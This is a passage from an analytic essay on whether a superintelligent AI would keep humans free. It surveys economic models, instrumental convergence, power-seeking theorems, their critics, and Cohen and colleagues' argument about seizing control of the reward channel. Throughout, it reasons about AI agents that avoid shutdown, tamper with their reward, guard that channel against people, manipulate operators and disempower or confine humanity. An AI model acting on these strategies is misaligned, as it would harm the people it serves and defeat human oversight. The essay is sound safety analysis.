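Raising the cost of building the substitutes from 20 units to 200 would raise the upper threshold only to about 0.99. As long as the substitutes bring in more per period than taxes do, a sufficiently patient agent will recover any finite cost. But if they bring in 4 or less, replacing humans is a loss at every discount factor, because the agent pays 20 and gets no more income than before. So a patient agent's choice depends almost entirely on whether the substitutes would bring in closer to 6 or 4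 per period.

Machines could leave the agent with more zinc than people do, even if they were no better at mining. Suppose people produce 8 units of zinc and keep 4, partly to live on and partly because they would otherwise stop working. The agent gets the other 4. Machines don't need an incentive to work. If they also produced 8 units but used only 2 in power and repairs, the agent would get 6.

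Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He says it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He adds that people might then pay it to do less harm, and that they would try harder to find a way if the harm were worse. That is true, but an AI that has no use for what people own would be difficult to pay, however hard they tried.

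A better answer for a defender of Thompson is that the agent could build the machines and still tax people, collecting both incomes. If people and machines didn't compete for anything, a patient agent would do both. So replacement threatens people only when the machines could use the land, energy or ore that people depend on.

### Why being worse at everything might not matter

In a footnote, Thompson argues that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at every job in the workshop, including winding bobbins. He still leaves the winding to the apprentice, because every hour he spends on it is an hour away from the loom. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would likewise leave making zinc to people, even if it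 were better at it, because it could use the same computing power for interstellar engineering or nanomachines.

The blogger and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic and gives his own example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, both end up with the same food as before. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so Freedonia gains from the trade even though Sylvania is worse at making both goods.

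Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show whether Freedonia should invade. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. The usual arithmetic also assumes that both sides will go on existing, which didn't hold for the British working horses once their work no longer paid for their feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the point about people, saying that the principle determines who should do which task to maximise total output, but not what anyone gets paid.

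Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the energy if it left a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 merely because he can afford it. He might pay that much for a biscuit he badly wanted, but not if someone else sold the same biscuit for less. To earn their sunlight, people would have to do more with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

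Yudkowsky is right that trade theory gives no reason to expect it. But people don't need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is roughly 5 millionths of the sunlight falling on the planet, before any losses in growing food. A defender of trade could therefore ask the agent for only that much energy. The trade would then depend on whether a person is worth more to the agent than whatever else it could do with 100 watts, and nobody knows how much thinking a superintelligence could get out of that. Even so, people living on a fixed supply of energy from the agent would have lost the Earth as it is now, and probably much of their independence.

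Some economic optimists would reject the comparison with horses. According to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, can specialise in what AIs leave to them, and would control the wealth that automation creates. This may well be true of an economy where people keep their property and their governments. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes another optimist, who grants that AI could make energy so expensive that people couldn't afford food, but expects governments to step in. No government can do that under Thompson's dominant AI. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gets the relation between trade and safety about right: comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but it provides no extra security to people who don't.

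### Trading with ants

A blunter objection is that we don't trade with ants, because they are so far beneath us that they have nothing to offer, and that a superintelligence would see us the same way.

But ants could do a lot for us. They could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops, look for leaks behind walls, or leave the kitchen when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3, and many people would pay more than that for a day of such work. We couldn't get most of these services by force, since dead ants can't work. The main reason we don't buy them is that we can't explain to ants what we want or promise them anything for doing it. An AI that can talk to people doesn't have this problem.

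So a huge gap in intelligence doesn't in itself rule out trade. If it did, Thompson's model would fail. But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee trade. We would stop hiring talking ants to clean pipes as soon as someone sold a robot that did it for less, and a superintelligence may eventually find people less useful than we would find those ants.

An agent that could alter people might prefer to make them more obedient rather than bargain with them or replace them. Our ancestors benefited greatly from wolves, mostly by breeding them into dogs. The agent would still have a human workforce, and the change would not count as a loss in Thompson's model, which measures only the zinc.

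### An AI that is afraid of its own helpers

The agent might never become a bandit. The economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a paperclip-making AI might choose not to become powerful enough to seize anything.

Gans imagines an economy in which any agent can take everything from those weaker than itself, and the paperclip AI starts as the weakest. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would soon be the stronger of the two. It would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's and use them to get more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off and gets its zinc by voluntary trade. Gans concludes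 that the paperclip AI's existence can't make people worse off.

Gans doubts that building a specialist that wants to hand over its winnings would solve this. The specialist could never be certain that it had enough power, or that nobody would need it again, so it might keep accumulating power with resources that the paperclip AI wanted. He takes more seriously the possibility that a single AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal. It would then need no separate specialist, and the danger would return. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. Thompson avoids the issue by assuming an AI strong enough to control any helpers it creates.

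Gans's argument is about whether an AI would seize power, and it offers humans little protection against being replaced once an AI has power. A machine doesn't need to be good at seizing power to mine zinc. Gans also expects his cautious AI to activate AIs that specialize in research, since they wouldn't directly accumulate power and it could withhold resources from them. An AI too cautious to take anything from humans by force might still put every human miner and scientist out of work.

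### If people supply ideas instead of zinc

Zinc suits Thompson's model because it is easy to weigh and because a slave's zinc is as good as a free miner's. Ideas are harder to measure, and their quality may depend on whether the thinker is free. If coerced thinking is worse, the agent would earn less by enslaving people than by taxing them, which gives it a reason, absent from the model, to leave them free. Taxing or robbing people also means something different when they produce ideas.

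An agent could copy every idea that people write down without depriving them of any, whereas taking a tonne of zinc would leave the miners a tonne short. The agent and people would therefore have little reason to fight over who gets the ideas. They would still compete for land and energy, and people might still be a threat to the agent.

For the same reason, the ideas people have already had don't protect them. The agent can copy those ideas and then kill the people who had them. Only future ideas give it a reason to keep people alive, because it can't steal a thought that nobody has had yet. Thompson's passing AI is a better guide here than his dominant one. The agent can see when a mine sends less zinc than usual, but it may have no way to tell that a mathematician has kept a proof to herself. This gives people some bargaining power, provided that the agent can't read their minds.

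People's ideas might also become less valuable to the agent over time, because it may have less to learn from them each year. If both T and s shrank by 40% in every period, even an agent that valued the future as highly as the present would value people's next contribution at only 0.6 times the current one. That is below the threshold of 2/3, so the agent would take everything. Its patience would protect people only if they kept producing ideas that were new to it.

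The burden of replacing people is also harder to guess. It depends on whether the agent can produce the kind of ideas people have, and on what it has to build to do so. A zinc-mining machine can be perfectly obedient, but obedient minds may be of little use for noticing the agent's mistakes. Minds independent enough to notice them might be at least as dangerous to the agent as the people they replaced.

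## The case from instrumental convergence against leaving humans free

If an agent let humans think freely because their ideas were useful, they would also make their own decisions, which would reduce its control over what happens next. If the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, such control is useful for almost any goal, so nearly every agent would have a reason to restrict human thought. The value of free human thought would have to outweigh that reason.

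### The same means for almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave one of the first full statements of instrumental convergence in 2008. He argued that advanced AIs of any design would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates three of these with the standard example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It tries to survive, because it expects there to be fewer paperclips if it doesn't. It protects its goal, because a later version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It also gathers resources, because it needs them to make paperclips.

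Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist, but he agrees with most of the substance. His list of convergent means also includes better technology and better thinking. He also explains why an agent with a modest goal would still seek more resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that it counted correctly, and then to verify that check. Each test is worth less than the last, but if the AI has nothing better to do with the resources, it will keep testing and acquiring more.

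Bostrom's treatment of information implies that defenders of free thought must show that people's thoughts would sometimes change what a superintelligence does, since they are useful to it only if they do. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. Information that never changes a decision is therefore worth nothing, however surprising it is.

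Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the informal case at greater length on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website's *Instrumental Convergence* lists reliability among the convergent means, along with survival, technology and resources. A superintelligence would prefer plans that are likely to work, and therefore plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

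This preference is a more direct reason to restrict human freedom than the wish for resources is. If a plan needs ten people to make the right decision, and each has a 99% chance of making it, the plan has a 90% chance of success. With a hundred people, the chance is 37%. An agent that could make the decisions itself would avoid nearly all of that risk.

The word "relevant" leaves people some freedom, since an agent has no need to decide what anyone has for dinner. The agent could also listen to people's advice but make every decision itself, which would give it the information without the risk. But people would then have no say in anything that mattered to the agent, including what happened to them.

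### The best-means test

Most arguments for keeping people try to show that they would be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think usefulness is much too weak a reason. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the same site, they say that people would have to be the best way for the AI to get something it wants. They suspect that optimists start with an outcome they like, such as a world where AIs keep us around, and then look for a reason an AI might want it. It is better to start with what the AI wants and ask how it could get more of that with fewer resources.

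*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. The AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and it could build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than our civilisation does. This answers an optimist who points out that human bodies are symmetrical from left to right and that people produce a great many car wheels.

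Suppose the AI values symmetry and has such a peculiar idea of it that nothing else compares with a human being. It would prize humans above everything else in the universe, but it probably still wouldn't leave them free. The people alive today aren't the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI would get more of what it wants by cloning the most symmetrical person it could find, or by engineering better ones. Letting them move around would also take more space and energy than storing them, so they would probably end up in something like a farm.

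The example works because the test applies twice. People have to be better than anything the AI could replace them with (step 3 of the argument for leaving people free), and free people have to be better than people the AI has bred, stored or steered (step 4). Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI devoted to truth would treat people the same way, because today's population wouldn't be the most efficient way to produce truths either.

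A means need not be the best one to be worth using, however, if the agent can use several at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has 100 units of resources to divide between machine advisers and human ones. If each unit yields 3 when spent on machines and 2 when spent on people, the agent should give everything to the machines. But a tenth adviser of the same kind usually adds less than the first. If x units spent on machines yield 3√x and y units spent on people yield 2√y, the best division is about 69 units for the machines and 31 for the people, even though any given number of units yields less when spent on people.

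The ideal share for people depends on how many other kinds of adviser there are. If the agent can build a thousand kinds of machine, each as good as the first and with its own diminishing returns, that share falls to about 0.04 units. The agent then does better without people if keeping them alive takes more than about 0.18 units.

The case therefore depends heavily on another of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims, that a superintelligence could design minds far more diverse than humans and much more efficient to run. They don't try to prove this, but it is plausible. Bostrom observes that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains, and the space of possible minds is presumably much larger than the part humans occupy. But variety doesn't guarantee independent errors, because an agent could design a thousand advisers that disagreed about everything else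 and still shared an assumption it had never noticed it was making.

### When the agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to support the informal case with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions, each always in one of a finite number of states. In every period, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action can change the region's state and use up or produce resources, which include anything that makes more actions available, such as technology. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

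An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. An AI that cares nothing for people is indifferent to the region where they live, so it will act there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it eventually recovers any resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but eventually generate enough to replace it.

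They prove that if a cheap lunch in such a region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. Caring about the region doesn't necessarily change this. If the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by at most 5 units, and the resources would add more than 5 units elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

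An indifferent agent will therefore leave people's region alone if it has no use for the resources there or if collecting them would use up more than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the Earth is such a region. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, roughly as much as three litres of petrol. They grant that there may be far more energy in space, but an agent that goes to the asteroids can also come back for the Earth, unless stripping it would use up more resources than it yielded.

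The theorems, however, cover any action that brings the agent new resources from a region, including buying zinc. An AI that taxed people every year, like Olson's stationary bandit, would satisfy them without killing anyone. The agent would use whichever method yields most. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it would trade with people if this were the easiest way to get resources, but they expect this only while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

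Their main illustration, the Bit Universe, does not allow trade. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and releases a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the human region holds four bits, the rest of the universe holds four 0s, and the agent is indifferent to the human region. If it leaves that region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four human bits, it can turn all four of its 0s into 1s, for a score of 4, so it burns them. An agent that also valued 1s in the human region would turn some of the bits there into 1s and burn others, leaving at most one 0. People who valued a particular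 pattern of bits there would lose it in both cases.

These bits are a stock, like zinc that people have already mined. The result changes if the region can keep producing resources. Suppose it contains a workshop that the agent can burn for 4 units of energy or leave running for 1 unit a period. Over 20 periods, burning the workshop at once yields 4 units and leaving it alone yields 20. Running it for 19 periods and burning it in the 20th yields 23. The general model allows for workshops like this, so it lets people produce something the agent needs. But the model also has a final period, and the people are safe only until then.

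The agent in the model has no use for help with thinking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that an agent able to find the best strategy in any realistic environment would have to be more or less omniscient. It knows what every action will do in every region, so people can't surprise it, and it makes no mistakes for them to correct. So we can't use the theorems to judge whether independent human minds would be worth keeping as a source of information. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending the model to agents with limited reasoning, which might have further convergent goals, such as learning logical truths that are difficult to compute.

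### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which actions are likely to be best for an agent when we know how its environment works but not what it wants. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives each state a number. The paper assumes the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes discounted reward.

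Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, Turner and colleagues take the best the agent could do from a given state under each of many reward functions, and average the results. If V is the largest discounted total of reward available from the state, R is the reward for being in that state now, and δ is the discount factor, the agent's power is

((1 − δ) ÷ δ) × the average of (V − R).

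The formula subtracts R because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total over the whole future into an average per period.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. A very patient agent with three states to choose from has a power of 3/4.

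"Most" has a technical meaning in this work. The rewards of any reward function can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. One action is at least as good as another for most reward functions if it wins in at least as many of these shuffles as it loses, whichever function we start with. For example, suppose an agent could end up in any of three places, one with a reward of 1 and the others with 0. If going right leads to two of the places and going left leads to the third, going right is better in two of the three shuffles.

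This count gives every shuffle equal weight, so we can't infer from it what most real AIs would want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

With this meaning of "most", they prove that an action tends to be better if it leaves the agent with a copy of every option the alternative would leave, plus some others. They also prove that agents concerned with their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of end states. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which leaves them only one state. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

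In another of their examples, a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. A superintelligence might spare humanity for the same reason. But the robot would keep just as many options if it locked the vase in a cupboard, so this reason for sparing humans is not a reason to leave them free.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. Moving to the more powerful position also isn't always better. In one of their examples, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is best in only a third of cases, and moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is best in the rest, because pursuing the extra power is usually a detour.

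In this model, killing everyone would reduce the agent's power if the agent could reach some state only with human help. The main theorems again assume that the agent acts optimally and so has nothing to learn, but an appendix relaxes this assumption. It describes an environment with five end states, two of which an agent would almost never discover by trial and error, because only one action in an astronomically large number leads to each. If rewards are again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that knows about three of the end states has a power of 3/4, and one that knows about all five has a power of 5/6.

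An adviser who pointed out the two hidden actions would therefore increase the agent's power by about 11%. Turner and colleagues don't discuss advisers, and the adviser in this example wouldn't need to be human or free. But the example shows how another mind could be useful to an agent that has overlooked something, even if the agent's goal has nothing to do with that mind.

### Three end states

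The same arithmetic can show how far an agent's wish to keep its options open would protect people. Suppose there are three possible end states: humans are gone, captive or free. The agent doesn't yet know which it will prefer. The value of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each has a one in three chance of proving best. If the agent kills everyone now, it can reach only one end state and expects a value of 1/2. If it confines everyone, it can later keep them captive, release them or kill them, so it can reach all three end states and expects 3/4.

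The agent therefore has a good reason to preserve people, but no reason yet to free them. Free people would also leave all three end states within reach, but only while they couldn't stop the agent from choosing. Let q be the chance that they make their freedom permanent before it has decided. It would then be stuck with one end state and expect 1/2, so leaving people free is worth

3/4 − q/4.

So far, freedom is at best as good as captivity.

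A defender could reply that captivity may be irreversible too. After ten generations in a habitat, people might not go back to thinking as their ancestors did, even if the agent opened the doors. Let r be the chance that confinement destroys the free end state for good. The agent would then have two end states left and expect 2/3, so captivity is worth

3/4 − r/12.

Freedom is now better if q is less than a third of r. If confinement were certain to destroy the free end state, the agent would leave people free as long as it thought they had less than a one in three chance of making their freedom permanent. If the risk were instead that they would destroy the agent, leaving it with nothing, the chance would have to be less than one in nine. So an agent confident of its own strength could have a reason to leave people free for now, but only if it thought that confinement did lasting damage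 and that it couldn't avoid the damage by steering people gently or keeping a smaller number free.

The example also overstates the agent's reason to keep people alive, because it treats "humans gone" as a single end state. Without people in the way, the agent could turn the Earth into paperclips, computers or telescopes, and any of these might prove best. Suppose there are 98 such end states, plus one with captive people and one with free people. Confining people keeps all 100 within reach and is worth 100/101. Killing them now leaves 98 and is worth 98/99. The advantage of keeping people alive falls from 1/4 to about 1/5,000, which even a small use of resources could outweigh. Even if the agent keeps people alive until its final choice, it has only a 2% chance of choosing an end state with any people in it.

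Yudkowsky and Soares argue informally along these lines. They say that there are far fewer scenarios in which an AI builds a flourishing human civilisation than scenarios in which it does something else. But the count depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could equally well split the free end state into 98 civilisations, each with its own art and science, and leave "humans gone" as one state, and the same arithmetic would then favour freedom. To know which division is right, we would have to know which differences the agent cares about, but the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

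### What the critics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad turns this weakness into an objection to Turner's theorems. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In every state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so most reward functions favour going there.

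Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. But then we would have to ask how the agent evaluates states, and we could no longer infer from the number of states that it would avoid shutdown. Or they could accept that the agent would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

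His broader complaint is that a means can be useful without being worth pursuing regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An argument that AIs would disempower humanity must therefore show both that power would help them and that they would care so little about everything else that they found the consequences acceptable.

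He is also unimpressed by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. He finds it plausible, but not new, that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and notes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. If the danger is that the agent gives the human region too little weight, he argues, its designers could increase that weight, and the agent would then put resources into the region. They could also limit how much the agent values additional resources, or make it averse to risk.

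These are fair objections to the claim that AIs in general will seize power. They are much less relevant to how an AI that cares nothing for people would treat them, since Thorstad accepts that it would treat them badly. His remedies give the agent a different final goal. Even an agent that placed a large weight on the human region might not leave people free. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region rearranges it until it has as many 1s as possible, whatever its inhabitants would have chosen.

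Another criticism is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that this problem may limit its use for prediction. The choice between killing people and keeping them may be one that can't be ranked. An agent gains land and energy if it kills people, and whatever they would have thought of if it keeps them. Neither set of options obviously contains a copy of the other, so the theorem about keeping options open doesn't determine which the agent should prefer. This weakens the case for killing people and the case for keeping them by about the same amount.

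Francis Heylighen, who expects superintelligence to come from a global brain, doubts that the single-minded agent in these models could exist. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a preprint from August 2026, he appeals to the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A game of chess with 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than any computer could search, and the real world has far more possibilities. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, along with the side effects of each remedy. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have to worry about rust.

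Heylighen argues that real intelligence relies on a large and partly inconsistent set of values, which determine what is relevant before any calculation starts. Humans get many of these values from evolution, and large language models pick up similar ones from the human writing they are trained on. He concludes that such a model, asked for the best way to make paperclips, would never propose making them out of people.

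Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs beat the best human players without searching all 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They have one goal and use shortcuts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that you can't predict a much stronger program's next move but can confidently predict that it will win. An agent could deal with obstacles in the same way, starting with the most serious ones it noticed, and people who might switch it off would be a far more serious obstacle than termites. Heylighen also accepts that reward hacking, in which an AI in training finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted, is a real problem.

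He may still be right that an agent forced to maximise one number would be less creative, and therefore less intelligent, than one with many values. In that case a purely reward-seeking superintelligence might never exist. That would be good news, but it wouldn't show that such an agent would leave people free if someone built one. And if an AI treats people well because of values it absorbed from human writing, then something like decency protects them, and the argument from usefulness was meant to work without that.

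### Removing a reason to harm people

If the critics are right, an AI would seek power much less eagerly than Omohundro and Bostrom expect. In the test for leaving people free, the agent would then care less about c, the resources people use, and p, the added chance that they make it lose everything. But the criticisms don't change g, the value the agent gets from people's free thought. If g is zero, the criticisms can at most make the agent indifferent to whether people are free.

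An agent that is indifferent to people might still leave them free for a while, because they are already more or less free and changing that would take effort. Suppose that steering everyone would take a share k of the agent's resources, and that steering would remove the risk p that free people pose to it and change nothing else. The agent then leaves people free whenever p is smaller than k, even if their thoughts are worthless to it.

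The protection is weak because p and k both change as the agent grows more capable. Suppose p is 0.1% and k is 1%, so steering people isn't worthwhile. Ten years later, better defences have reduced p to 0.05%, but better surveillance has reduced k to 0.01%, and the agent starts to steer. The critics give no reason to expect p to fall faster than k.

Thorstad reports that one critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, thinks in *Instrumental Divergence* that disempowering humans might close off options for an agent, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. For instance, an agent that has subdued everyone can no longer strike a bargain that the other side was free to refuse, or get an opinion from someone who isn't afraid of it. Gallow also distinguishes between preserving options and maximizing the chance that they remain. An agent that only avoided closing off options itself might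 not confine people just to stop them from closing some off later.

However, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an AI's designers, only a few values are convergent. These include preserving options and leaving less of the future to chance. Preserving options gives the agent a reason to keep people free, but free people leave more to chance, which gives it a reason to control them. The agent might also satisfy its interest in other agents by building some, and would then have to decide whether they were as useful to it as minds it hadn't designed.

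## How the answer depends on where the reward comes from

In Turner's theorems, a reward function describes what the agent wants, and nothing the agent does can alter it. A real reward must reach the agent through something physical, such as a wire, a camera or an engineer's keyboard, and a powerful agent could interfere with any of these. Whether the agent has a use for people depends on which part of this process it cares about.

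Suppose developers train an AI to design bridges, and an engineer scores each design from 0 to 10. The trained AI might want to receive tens, it might want the engineer to approve of its work, or it might want bridges with as many cables as possible because those designs happened to score well. All three AIs could produce the same designs during training. People describe all three as seeking reward, but strictly only the first is a reward-seeking agent. If they became superintelligent, they would treat the engineer very differently from one another.

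### An agent that wants the number

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable enough agent would seize the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward).

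Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the AI receives that number as its reward. The box removes developers' usual worry that they have chosen a poor measure of what they want, but he argues that the plan can still fail.

The AI has two good explanations of its past rewards. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records, and so far the two numbers have always matched. The AI can test which explanation is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the AI concludes that its reward depends on what the camera records. It can then ignore the box and the state of the world, and work on controlling what the camera records.

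The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding out.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the box theory vastly more likely than the camera theory.
4. It can test the two theories without giving up much reward.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to control the camera for good.
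6. It will probably beat less capable opponents at any game it can win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 get the agent to hold up the piece of paper, and 5 and 6 let it act on the result.

Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for some agents. For a chess program, the theory that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the theory that the program is on a planet, inside a computer that someone could tamper with. But an agent that does useful work in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera theory adds little complexity.

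Developers could try to rule out the theory by holding up pieces of paper during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. The AI might then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough complications like this might make the theory too elaborate for the AI to consider, and he would like someone to find out.

An agent that believed the camera theory would have to guard the camera as well as control it, because people who noticed what it was doing would switch it off. It would also keep reducing the risk of losing its reward, however small that risk already was. If comet defences would cut the risk over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would build them, since its goal gives it no reason to save energy, even energy that people want for growing food. In an article for The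 Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

There are milder precedents for taking a reward directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions drugs that people take for pleasure, and a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The danger in Cohen's argument comes from planning far into the future, which rats can't do, so their harmlessness doesn't count against it.

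Human ideas would be useful to this agent only if they helped it protect the number. Suppose ε is the chance that it loses its reward for good if there are no people. Free people might reduce that chance by h, perhaps by spotting a comet that the agent's telescopes missed. They might also add p, because they could revolt, and r, because they use resources that could have gone into defences. The agent gains from leaving them free only if

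h > p + r.

But h can't be greater than ε, because no idea can reduce a danger below zero. If the agent has already reduced ε to one in a million, even a perfect set of ideas isn't worth a two-in-a-million chance of revolt. A new theory of gravity would be worth nothing to the agent unless it helped reduce the danger from comets, and the agent could get that help from astronomers it kept locked up.

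Competition between AIs might not protect people from agents like this. In Thompson's market for theft, people could move to a rival that took less. But Cohen expects two equally powerful reward-seeking agents to cooperate, because each can have its maximum reward without reducing the other's, and the same comet defences protect both. Neither would then have any use for people fleeing the other.

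His conclusion depends on the agent caring about the distant future. An agent that wants only the reward it gets in the next hour has little time for experiments, and would have trouble taking over the world before the hour ends. Cohen proposes sealing such an AI in a room with an operator, who asks it questions and scores the answers. The AI cares only about the scores it gets before the operator opens the door. It might manipulate the operator, but he points out that the damage would be limited to one person's brain. Everyone else would stay free whether or not they were useful to the AI, because nothing outside the room could affect its score.

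Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible. It therefore avoids radically new actions, such as killing everyone, and might leave people free simply because they already are. Both designs look promising for safety, but neither gives the agent a reason to value what people think.

### An agent that is easy to satisfy

A limit on reward limits what the agent can gain by taking over, provided that someone is already giving it reward. If it receives 99% of the maximum possible reward, a successful takeover would gain it about 1% more, and a failed one could lose it everything.

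*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to take advantage of this. It compares an AI's wish for reward to hunger. Hungry people can be good even though hunger isn't a moral motive, and they have less reason to steal in a society where everyone can get food honestly.

Suppose an AI wants a high score on each task and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Developers could promise it the maximum score every time unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. If the AI wanted the score to be used in training, they could calculate the resulting change to the model and never use the changed model. Rewarding the AI this way would take very few resources.

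To find the right payment, they would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If the AI is indifferent, the payment is worth 99% of the best it could get. An AI with no other unintended wishes should then rebel only if its chance of success is greater than

0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying.

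An AI that is 90% confident the developers will deliver its promised reward needs about an 89% chance of success before it will rebel, but one that is only 50% confident will rebel at even odds. The developers' honesty therefore protects people almost as much as the reward does.

It may be hard to discover what an AI wants. Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it wouldn't choose. Giving an AI what it wants could also backfire. If 90% of its unintended motivation were a wish for reward and 10% a wish for power, satisfying the wish for reward would leave power as the main thing it still wanted.

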